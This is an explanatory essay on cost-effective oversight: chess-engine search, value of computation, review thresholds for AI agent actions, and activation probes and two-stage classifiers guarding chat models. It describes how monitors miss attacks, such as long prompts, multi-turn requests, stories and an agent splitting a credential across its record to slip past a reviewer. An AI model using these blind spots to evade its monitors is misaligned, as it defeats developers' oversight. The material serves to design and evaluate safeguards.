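In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading chess engine of the day, with a much more selective search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced the program, which learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish. In 100 games at a minute per move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

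For each position, AlphaZero's neural network estimates how promising each move is and how the game is likely to end. The search favors moves that look promising, have led to good positions so far, or have had few visits. Because the search favors moves with few visits, a move that the network underrates gains priority as other moves are visited more.

Silver and colleagues, citing Shannon, called AlphaZero's selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". The likeness is loose. In a minute AlphaZero examined 4.8 million positions, while de Groot's master considered 44. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but it did more than a thousandth of the computation, because it evaluated positions with a deep neural network on specialized chips, while Stockfish used a handmade formula on ordinary processors. Still, the match shows that better judgment about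 where to look can make up for examining far fewer positions.

Current engines combine learned judgment with very fast search. In 2020, Stockfish added a small neural network for scoring positions, and in 2024 it dropped its handwritten scoring formula. It still uses alpha-beta search, and on the best hardware Stockfish 18, released in 2026, searches more than 500 million positions a second. The developers train its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored with a network from Leela, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero.

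For two years Stockfish even scored positions in two tiers. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, added a second, smaller network for positions where one side was far ahead. If the small network scored the position as close, the engine scored it again with the large one. The developers removed the small network in 2026, which suggests that a faster first tier can save time and still be barely worth having. The release notes for Stockfish 19 say that the removal improved play in positions that the engine had judged badly, but NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) records that the change had failed a test meant to show that it did no harm in very long games.

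### Which kinds of selection worked

In the history of chess programs, selective search worked when programs gave every move at least a shallow look and had a rule for looking again, but failed when they dropped moves unseen based on a crude first impression. Programs can play strongly without selection. In *Reduced depth search after Fail high at the root*, the programmer Michael Chaly, posting as Viz, guessed that Stockfish with nothing but alpha-beta would still rate about 3,000 on a list of chess engines. But selection lets a program search much deeper in the same time, so even very fast machines benefit from it.

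The lesson has exceptions, because modern engines do skip some moves without examining them. Near the end of a line, for example, Stockfish skips moves that could not plausibly gain enough to matter. It also uses null-move pruning, which searches a position as if the player had passed instead of moving. If a shallower search shows that the player's position is still good enough, the engine stops examining that line, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good. The assumption fails in positions where every move makes things worse, so the engine tries to detect those and not use the shortcut there. Skipping can therefore work when there is a specific reason to expect it to be safe and the program can detect where that reason doesn't apply.

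A rule for searching moves a second time also depends on what the first search can reveal. In the worked example, the rook move got a second search because its shallow score was surprisingly high. The bishop retreat was better, but its shallow score didn't distinguish it from the moves that deserved to be skipped.

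## When is a deeper look worth its cost?

A deeper look is worthwhile if it could change a decision and the expected improvement is larger than the cost of looking. This is true for a chess player choosing a move, and for a company deciding which of an AI system's actions to review. Decision theorists measure it with a quantity called the value of computation:

value of computation = expected value of the best choice after thinking − value of the choice that looks best now − cost of thinking

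The idea grew out of work in the 1960s on how much information is worth to a decision-maker. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), I. J. Good proposed in 1968 using it to control chess programs. Russell and Wefald turned it into a working method for game programs in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989).

Suppose a chess player can choose between a safe move, which gives her a 60% chance of winning, and a knight sacrifice. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the sacrifice works. Her chance of winning would be 90% if it works and 30% if it doesn't. The sacrifice therefore gives her a 48% chance on average, so if she had to move now, she would play the safe move.

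She can find out whether the sacrifice works by calculating for five minutes. If it works, she plays it and has a 90% chance. If it doesn't, she plays the safe move and has a 60% chance. Her average chance after thinking is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%, which is 9 percentage points higher than if she plays the safe move without thinking. If having five minutes less later in the game lowers her chance by 3 points, the value of computation is 6 points, and she should think.

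Uncertainty is a reason to think only when it affects the decision. Suppose the safe move now gives her a 95% chance, and the sacrifice is worse even if it works. She is just as unsure about the sacrifice as before, but no result could change her choice, so the expected gain from thinking is zero and she would only lose time.

Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper first published in 1990, gives a general formula for the expected gain from examining a rival to the current best move:

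expected gain = ∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, for all x above α

Here α is the value of the current best move, and p(x) is the probability density of the rival move's value after the program has examined it. Only results above α count, because only they would change the move. In the knight example, the formula reduces to 0.3 × (90% − 60%), or 9 percentage points. Russek and colleagues estimated the same kind of benefit in online chess games, before any deduction for thinking time.

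Russell's program examined whichever positions had the highest expected gain minus cost, and moved when no position was worth examining. It won six of eight games of Othello against a six-ply alpha-beta search while examining about a sixtieth as many positions. Eight games is a small test, and the count of positions excludes the time the program spent choosing them.

### Deciding whether to think also takes effort

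Choosing the best sequence of computations can be harder than solving the original problem. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, notes that a program that tries to choose its computations perfectly may do worse than one that doesn't choose them at all, although one that chooses by rough estimate can do better than both. Similarly, a screen for an AI system saves nothing if deciding what to review takes as much work as reviewing it.

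A common shortcut is to estimate the value of one more step of thinking and stop when no single step is worth its cost. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever thinking further is right under this rule, it is also right under the best possible policy. But following the rule often means stopping too early, because it can take several steps to change one's mind. Russell and Wefald's full definition of a step's value, as stated in *Learning to select computations* (2017), avoids this problem by counting the combined benefit of the step and the best steps that could follow it, minus their total cost.

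A reviewer who reads an agent's record one action at a time could make the same mistake and stop before reaching the second half of a split login credential, as in the OpenAI case.

### When an action deserves review

A similar calculation tells a company when to review an AI system's action. Suppose the action goes ahead unless a reviewer flags it, and the company blocks everything the reviewer flags. The calculation needs six quantities:

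- p is the probability that the action is harmful, given the screen's score.
- L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- c is the cost of a review.
- r is the reviewer's recall.
- q is the reviewer's false positive rate.
- F is the cost of a false alarm, such as delayed work.

Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, the company pays c, still suffers the harm that the reviewer misses, and sometimes blocks a harmless action. Its expected loss is then c + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)qF. Review pays when this is less than pL, which happens when:

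p > (c + qF) / (rL + qF)

For example, suppose a review costs 2 cents, a false alarm costs $1, and the reviewer has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If a harmful action would cost $1, review is worth its cost when the probability of harm is above about 7%. If it would cost $10,000, the threshold falls to about 8 in a million. An action can therefore be worth reviewing even if the screen gives it a very low probability of harm.

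False alarms matter more than the price of review in this example. Each review of a harmless action costs 2 cents directly and another 5 cents in expected false alarms. When the potential loss is $1, making reviews free would lower the threshold from 7.4% to 5.3%. Halving the reviewer's false positive rate instead would lower it to 4.9%.

A threshold of 8 in a million is hard to apply, because a developer would need millions of cases with similar scores to check that the screen's estimates are accurate. The screen would also have to miss very few harmful actions. In the earlier example of a million actions, about 10 per million of the actions the screen let through were harmful, so even those actions would be worth reviewing. When the stakes are this high, it may be simpler to review every action of a given type, such as every transfer of customer data.

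The formula also includes only the benefit of getting this one action right. A review that catches a harmful action may also reveal that the agent has been misbehaving for days, or give developers an example they can use to improve the screen. Both are reasons to review somewhat more than the formula implies.

### Allow, review or block

The simplest tiered system clears every action that scores below a single threshold and escalates the rest. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this design at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They suggest that a screen could instead sort cases into harmless, harmful and unsure, and escalate only the unsure ones. This requires a second threshold, above which the system blocks an action without review.

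Blocking without review has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because it causes a false alarm whenever the action is harmless. It is cheaper than review when:

p > ((1 − q)F − c) / ((1 − r)L + (1 − q)F)

With the same reviewer and costs as before, the two thresholds are:

| Loss if the action is harmful | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 7.4% | 89% |
| $100 | 0.08% | 8.5% |
| $10,000 | 0.0008% | 0.09% |

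Review is worthwhile when the estimated probability of harm falls between the two thresholds. For a potential loss of $100, that whole range is below 8.5%, so every action in it is probably harmless by the screen's estimate. A system that escalated only cases with scores near 50% would review none of them. Review helps when it is unclear whether to allow or block an action, and when a miss costs far more than a false alarm, this happens at low probabilities of harm.

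In the last row of the table, the company blocks actions that are more than 99.9% likely to be harmless, because the reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions and a false alarm costs only $1. Stopping an important action by mistake may cost much more. If a false alarm costs $100, review is worth its cost when the probability of harm is between about 0.06% and 8.7%. If reviews are expensive or inaccurate enough, the two thresholds meet, and the company should allow or block each action without review.

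Doctors use a similar pair of thresholds, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that a doctor should rule out a disease without testing when it is unlikely enough, treat it without testing when it is likely enough, and test in between. The reason, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, is that a test is useful only if the result is likely to affect the patient's care.

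### Spending a fixed budget

A company often has a fixed amount of reviewing time, too little to cover every case above the threshold. It should then rank cases by expected benefit per hour of review. The expected benefit of a review, not counting the time it takes, is prL − (1 − p)qF, which is the expected harm it prevents minus the expected harm from false alarms.

Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes, enough to read either one long transcript with an expected benefit of $90 or six short ones, at five minutes each, with an expected benefit of $40 each. If the reviewer ranks them by benefit per transcript, the long one comes first and the expected gain is $90. Ranking by benefit per minute puts the short ones first, at $8 a minute against $3, and raises the expected gain to $240.

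This ranking works because moving a minute from a case with a lower return to one with a higher return always increases the total return. The result can be slightly worse than the best possible when cases are long compared with the budget, since a long case may not fit into the remaining time. This hardly matters with thousands of short cases.

Ranking actions only by their probability of harm can waste most of the budget. An action with a 10% chance of causing $10 of damage has an expected loss of $1. An action with a 0.1% chance of causing $100,000 of damage has an expected loss of $100, yet it would rank lower.

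A similar principle applies to chains of language models in which a cheap model passes a question to a more expensive one when its confidence is low. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows that with the best confidence thresholds, the expected gain in accuracy per unit of expected cost is the same at every point where one model hands over to the next. If one handover had a higher return than another, the designer could do better by escalating more there and less elsewhere.

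### What several stages cost and catch

Two formulas describe a system with a screen and a reviewer:

- average cost per case = screen cost + escalated share × review cost
- overall recall = screen's recall × reviewer's recall among escalated cases

If a review costs 2 cents, and the screen costs 0.02 cents and escalates 5% of cases, the average cost per case is 0.12 cents, or 6% of the cost of reviewing everything. Making the screen ten times cheaper would lower this only to 0.102 cents, while halving the share of cases it escalates would lower it to 0.07 cents. Once a screen is cheap, making it more selective is usually better than making it cheaper, as long as it doesn't miss more harm.

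The reviewer's recall can be higher on escalated cases than on all cases, because a screen tends to catch the more obvious harmful actions, which are also easier for the reviewer to catch. For example, a reviewer that catches 95% of all harmful actions might catch 98% of those escalated by a screen with 90% recall, for an overall recall of 88%.

A face detector shows how well this can work when the target is very rare. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, scanned photographs by checking small windows at many positions and sizes. Their test set had 507 faces and 75 million windows, or roughly 150,000 windows per face. The detector compared the brightness of neighboring rectangles, since the area around the eyes, for example, is often darker than the cheeks. It had 38 stages with a total of 6,061 of these comparisons, and a window had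 to pass every stage to count as a face.

The first two stages rejected most windows, so the detector evaluated an average of 10 features per window. It was about 15 times faster than a leading earlier detector. At a setting that gave 95 false detections, it found 92.9% of the faces, compared with 89.2% for the earlier detector.

Some of that speed came from using simpler features. In a longer report, *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (2001), Viola and Jones isolated the effect of the stages by comparing a single classifier with 200 features to a cascade of ten stages with 20 features each. Accuracy was about the same, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster.

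Viola and Jones also calculated how low each stage's miss rate must be. If each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and passes 30% of the windows without faces, the cascade keeps 90% of faces and passes about 6 in a million of the other windows. If each stage kept only 90% of the faces, the cascade would keep 35%. Each stage also receives harder cases than the one before, because earlier stages have removed the easy ones. Developers should therefore measure a reviewer's errors on the cases it will receive.

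Most cascades of language models don't need many stages. Bouchard tested them on five sets of questions, using a pool of eight models. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than choosing a single model. Allowing more than two models didn't improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. When Bouchard replaced the models' confidence scores with simulated ones that indicated much more reliably whether an answer was correct, longer cascades helped on four of the five sets. So extra stages seem worthwhile only if each stage is good at recognizing which cases to pass on.

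As in the million-action example, a screen can remove many of the reviewer's false alarms if the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues think this is why some of their cascades were slightly more accurate than the strongest monitor alone. They warn that the advantage may disappear if attackers learn to get past the screen.

### When a screen's confidence is a poor guide

Many cascades escalate a case whenever the first model is unsure of its answer. The classic justification is a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives a form of the rule in which a classifier should decline when its expected loss from answering is greater than the penalty for declining. This works for a cascade if the second model is always right, because escalating then reduces the chance of error by exactly the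 first model's chance of error.

Real reviewers make mistakes too, and more of them on some cases than on others. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for two imperfect models. The first model should pass on a case when:

probability that the second model is right − probability that the first is right > cost of using the second

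Suppose a screen is 60% likely to be right about one case and 80% about another, while the reviewer is 65% likely to be right about the first and 99% about the second. Review adds 5 percentage points of accuracy in the first case and 19 in the second, but a rule based on the screen's confidence would escalate the first case before the second. Such a rule works well enough when the cases it escalates first are also those where review adds the most accuracy, as they are if the reviewer is equally reliable on every case.

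Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated three situations where a deeper look isn't worth taking, using models that classify images. In one, the second model was a specialist trained on all the dog images but very few others. The first model was often unsure about images of other things and passed them to the specialist, which didn't help. A reviewer of AI agents could have the same problem if it is excellent at spotting malicious code but poor at judging financial advice.

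In the second situation, some of the training images had random labels. Neither model could do better than chance on those classes, so escalating them wasted effort. Escalating actions that a company's rules don't clearly allow or forbid would also waste effort if careful reviewers would disagree about them.

The third situation was a change between training and use. Both models were trained on many images of some classes and few of others, but in use all classes appeared equally often. The larger model was better at classifying the rare classes, and the smaller model's confidence did not reliably show which images needed the larger model. The confidence of a screen trained on ordinary office tasks might be similarly unreliable when customers start using agents for laboratory work.

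One remedy is to train a small additional model to predict, from the first model's output alone, where the second will do better. This improved accuracy in all three situations, but made little difference when both models were generalists trained on clean, representative data. It also failed to generalize in one test where the specialist had seen somewhat more images of other things, which made its advantage harder to predict. To train such a predictor for AI oversight, a company would have to run its reviewer on a sample of all cases, including those the screen was confident about.

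## Can a model's own activations serve as the cheap screen?

A language model's own activations work well as a first screen, provided that a stronger monitor reviews what the screen escalates. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and an activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. Good probes are about as accurate as a separate, medium-sized language model and take almost no compute to run. But they can fail almost completely on kinds of text missing from their training data, such as very long prompts.

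### Why a probe costs so little

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each list has 8,192 numbers. The lists carry information about what the text means, because the model uses them to work out what to write next. A probe gets this information from lists that the model computes anyway, while a separate monitor has to process the text from the beginning to get similar information.

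The simplest kind, a linear probe, reads one layer and gives each token a score:

token score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the token's list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ then turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Developers find w and b by training the probe on examples labeled harmful or harmless, without changing the model itself.

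McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimated that a slightly more elaborate probe on Llama-3.3-70B takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion, a million times as many. The estimate for the probe leaves out the computation that produces the activations, and this is reasonable only for whoever runs the model. A customer who uses a model over the internet normally can't see its activations, so they can't use a probe.

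### From token scores to a verdict

To judge a whole text, a probe has to combine its token scores into one, a step called pooling. Averaging the scores, the obvious method, can hide a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, and 20 of them ask for help with an attack. If those 20 score 0.95 and the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.052, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

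Using the highest token score instead would give 0.95 however long the prompt is. But then one misleading token is enough for a false alarm, and longer prompts are more likely to contain one. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a high score, only about 1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts contain such a token, but nearly all harmless million-token prompts do.

A compromise is to average over a short stretch of text at a time and use the highest of these averages. Cunningham and colleagues did this with an exponential moving average:

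average at token t = 0.5 × score of token t + 0.5 × average at token t − 1

If all the other tokens score 0, a single token with a score of 1 raises the average only to 0.5, but four in a row raise it to 0.94. The probe therefore responds more strongly to a harmful phrase than to a stray word.

Another option is an attention probe, which learns a second list of weights that sets how much each token counts toward the average. Informative words can then count for more than filler.

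### A probe for high stakes

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answers or actions could have serious consequences. The probes screen for stakes rather than suspicious behavior, and a question about a medical emergency is high-stakes even if nobody means any harm.

McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, then tested them on six existing datasets, including medical records, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. On average, the best probes ranked a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time, about as often as separate monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The test was somewhat easier than real use, because GPT-4o also labeled the test conversations and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones.

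The probes did less well when false alarms had to be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone if false alarms affected users directly. They suggest that a first stage could tolerate a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, at which the probes catch far more. But a screen that escalates 20% of traffic can cut the cost of review by at most a factor of five.

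Their cascade sent the conversations that the probe was least sure about to a language model, then averaged the two scores. One 8-billion-parameter monitor did as well checking 40% of conversations as checking all of them. In general, cascades matched the accuracy of a language-model monitor with a half to a third of the compute, but they did not beat the strongest monitor, which used Llama-3.3-70B itself.

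The cascade treated scores near the median as uncertain. This suited the test data, in which half of the conversations were high-stakes. If only one in a thousand were, the median conversation would be clearly low-stakes and not worth reviewing. A company would have to escalate conversations with scores much nearer the top of the range.

Some of the probe's mistakes came from individual words. It classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also misclassify requests for "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes, along with harmful requests added to harmless ones, such as planning a trip to Barcelona and then harassing people in the street.

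Training the probes on labeled examples from the setting where they would be used helped considerably. As few as 32 examples made a clear difference, and with more, the probes outperformed the Llama-3.3-70B monitor. But that monitor got only written instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better with the same training data.

### How a weaker screen can improve a stronger reviewer

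Cunningham and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. They compared the probes with separate monitors of several sizes. The moving-average probe did about as well as a monitor 2% of the size of the main model. The probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest monitor, which was 0.6% of the main model's size.

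They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a monitor, reusing the computation from all the earlier layers. This monitor used around 4% as much compute as the main model. It was more accurate than any of the probes and about as good as a separate monitor that used 25% as much.

Screening with either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer cut the total cost more than tenfold, with little loss of accuracy, when the largest monitor was the reviewer. The saving is approximate because Anthropic kept the model's design secret and published only illustrative costs. Anthropic later used a linear probe as a first stage in Constitutional Classifiers++, a newer set of monitors for chat models.

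Some of Cunningham and colleagues' cascades beat the largest monitor alone, which they attribute to the monitors making uncorrelated errors, or mistakes on different prompts. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A company adds a probe with a low threshold, which escalates 99% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones to the reviewer. If the errors are independent, the cascade catches 94% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags only 0.2% of harmless ones. The company can then lower the reviewer's threshold until the cascade catches 95% again, and will probably still have fewer false alarms than with the reviewer alone.

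Probes and ordinary monitors may well make different mistakes, because one reads activations and the other reads text. But the Anthropic study did not test the probes against people trying to get past them, since its real attacks targeted other monitors on other models.

### When the prompts get longer

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to screen for because they resemble legitimate security work. A student might ask how a famous data breach happened, or a programmer might want to find the weaknesses in her own code.

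The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, since including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The long attacks were mostly ordinary computer code, with a harmful request before, after or in the middle of it. The researchers set each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss.

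| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Redesigned probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack, as one would expect when a harmful phrase is averaged with hundreds of thousands of other tokens. The attention probe did little better. It can give the phrase extra weight, but the other tokens can still outweigh it. The moving average solved that problem but caused false alarms, because a very long prompt gives it many chances to raise one.

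The redesigned probe combines the last two methods. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average in each window, and uses the highest result:

probe score = highest value, over all windows, of Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Here sⱼ is the score of a token in the window, and aⱼ is its attention weight. A harmful phrase only has to outweigh the other tokens in its window, however long the prompt is. A stray token with a high score has less effect than it would with a simple maximum, because its neighbors also count.

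Kramár and colleagues also tried a design called MultiMax, which learns several ways of scoring tokens and adds up the highest score from each. One version missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, though other versions had far fewer false alarms. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it, tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at some similar to MultiMax by itself.

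The redesigned probe still had the other problems. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. When another model rewrote each attack as part of a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. But the probe missed only 2% of known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules, compared with 9% for Flash.

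These rates also depend heavily on how a developer weighs misses against false alarms. In an earlier version of the analysis, where a miss counted for a fifth as much, the same design missed 10% of the long attacks and 70% of those rewritten as stories.

### Why escalating more cases raised the error

Google's cascade used Flash to classify only the prompts that scored between two thresholds. The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

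The cost figure is a little puzzling, because sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, unless the escalated prompts are unusually short. According to an appendix, the best version escalated about 3%, which would bring the cost closer to a fiftieth. The lower error is also uncertain. The error bars are wide and overlap, and Kramár and colleagues used the test data to find the best share to escalate, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. There is stronger evidence that the cascade was about as good as Flash and much cheaper.

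Escalating more than the best share of prompts to Flash raised the error again, even though Flash was more accurate than the probe overall. An invented example shows how this can happen. The probe is unsure about 80 out of 1,000 prompts.

| | Probe's errors | Flash's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80 prompts where the probe is unsure | 30 | 10 |
| 920 prompts where the probe is confident | 10 | 15 |
| All 1,000 prompts | 40 | 25 |

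If Flash decides only the 80 unsure cases, the cascade makes 20 errors, fewer than either monitor makes alone. If Flash also decides the other 920, it corrects some of the probe's mistakes but adds more of its own, and the total rises to 25. A cascade should therefore escalate only the cases where the reviewer is more likely than the screen to be right, even if further reviews are free.

A more capable reviewer didn't help either. Gemini 2.5 Pro is larger and more expensive than Flash, but cascades that used it had a higher error at every cost. Pro gave fewer false alarms on legitimate security questions but missed about twice as many of the short attacks.

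Google has since put probes into its live Gemini products. The study informed that decision, but its figures come from test sets, so they don't show how well the live probes work.

### Probes in live systems

Later in 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues) described a probe with only about 350,000 parameters for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe updates a running memory at every token, so it can take into account what happened much earlier in a session.

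Most earlier probes learned from a single label for a whole conversation or turn. Alfano and colleagues divided conversations into over a million chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk. They wanted the probe to flag a harmful request but not the refusal that follows it.

They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and Kimi K3, a large language model prompted to do the same task, caught 72.7%. But the probe had been trained on the million labeled chunks, whereas Kimi K3 had only written instructions. The gap was also much smaller for whole sessions, where the probe flagged 94.1% of those containing harm and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. So the probe's advantage was mostly in finding where in a session the harm was.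 That is useful for stopping an agent partway through a task, but matters less for deciding which sessions to review afterwards.

Language models were still better at avoiding false alarms in ordinary work. Among 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 scored whole sessions while the probe checked every token. A company could have a language model review only the sessions that the probe flags, which would be fewer than 1 in 100 for this kind of work.

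Running the probe slowed the system somewhat. In a test with 64 simultaneous users, Beam ran on four graphics processors, and users received each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of those processors, the system produced 4.8% less text, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware.

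Much of the difficulty is in the software. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library for running probes inside the programs that serve language models. These programs process tokens from many users in one batch, so the library has to work out which activations belong to which user. It can make the model wait for a probe's result, but on a busy server a slow probe then delays everyone in the batch. It can also run the probe in the background, which delays nobody, but then the probe can't stop a response. Khatri points out that the added delay depends on how many tokens and layers a probe reads and how much computation it does on them, not on the size of the model.

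### Many probes at once

A company that wants to screen for dozens of harms may need dozens of probes. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) presents very small probes designed for this purpose. They use a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. Each probe combines a few of these features with simple logic. For example, a probe might flag a message as spam if it mentions an offer and does not end with a person's name.

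On 24 text-classification tasks, the main version of these probes used an average of 3.8 features each and was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the best ordinary probes. Running 1,000 of them at once slowed the model by 2% to 3%. Larger probes that read every layer and token slowed it by 19% to 34%. A person can also read a GateWatch rule and notice if it relies on a misleading shortcut, although the feature descriptions are sometimes vague or wrong.

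The tasks included recognizing spam and clickbait, so the results are only weak evidence about monitoring agents. The probes did well when the answer depended on which concepts appeared in a text, but did worse when it depended on how statements related to each other, where they trailed a probe that used all of the autoencoder's features by 5.6 percentage points. This could be a serious weakness in oversight, because whether an action such as deleting a database is harmful often depends on whether the user asked for it.

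Every probe also depends on the version of the model it was trained on. An update can change what the activations mean, so the probe's old weights may no longer fit. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine updates. A company should therefore test its probes again whenever it changes the model. Retraining them need not take long, since McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on a single graphics processor once they had computed the activations.

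## How do two-stage classifiers guard chat models against misuse?

Two-stage classifiers are cascades with one screen and one reviewer, and they can block a chat model's answers. Anthropic uses them to stop people from getting help with weapons, and OpenAI uses them to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's current design uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single monitor it was developed from, and refuses about one request in 2,000. Expert testers have still broken systems of both kinds, sometimes within hours.

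### Anthropic's first version had no tiers

The first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, were two language models that checked every exchange. One read the user's request, and the other read the chat model's answer as it appeared. Sharma and colleagues trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allowed explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote both allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and the researchers created more by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

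In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without the classifiers. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation and caused the 0.38-point rise in refusals mentioned earlier.

The design could also miss answers that look harmless alone but are clearly harmful in light of the question, because the monitor that read the answers wasn't given the questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) fixes this with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request first and then keeps checking the answer, together with the request, as the answer is written. Testers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. But the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a larger model had to read all the answers.

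### Escalating instead of refusing

Anthropic's researchers then split the exchange classifier into two stages. A small model reads every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a model about three times its size, and only an escalated exchange can end in a refusal.

As in the million-action example, the first stage can therefore flag freely, because a false alarm only leads to a second check, and users never notice most false alarms. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this escalation to passing a request up to a manager. Anthropic set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier testing.

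About 10% of traffic went to the second stage. If a second-stage check uses one unit of compute, the first stage uses a third of a unit on every exchange, and the second adds an average of 0.1 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of the 0.43-unit total.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, mostly because the second-stage classifier had been updated. Built on a newer model with more efficient software, that classifier alone used about three times less compute than its predecessor. Tiering accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 estimated above.

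The next thing to improve is the cost of the first stage, which makes up 77% of the total. Even if that stage escalated nothing, the total would fall by only 23%.

### A probe as the first stage

The first stage of the final version is a linear probe that reads the chat model's own activations at every layer and requires almost no extra computation. In a test on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The average computation is then about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier 0.43, which is the saving the researchers report. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the original exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

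The system refused 0.05% of requests in that test, so fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. If the probe had refused everything it flagged, it would have refused about 55,000 requests per million instead of 500. The probe was also more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific questions, but in this system that mostly just adds some computation.

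In many cascades the reviewer's verdict replaces the screen's. Anthropic's system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

These are raw scores, not yet converted to numbers between 0 and 1, so they can be negative. In an invented example, the system refuses when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25 and the system allows the answer. If the probe gives +4 instead, the final score is +0.85 and the system refuses, even though the stronger monitor scored the exchange as harmless.

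Giving the probe more than half the weight makes sense if it detects things that the second-stage classifier misses. The researchers tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe did nearly as well as the second-stage classifier, and the two combined did much better than either. Their scores were also less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers of different sizes. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the test data, which usually makes results look a little better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

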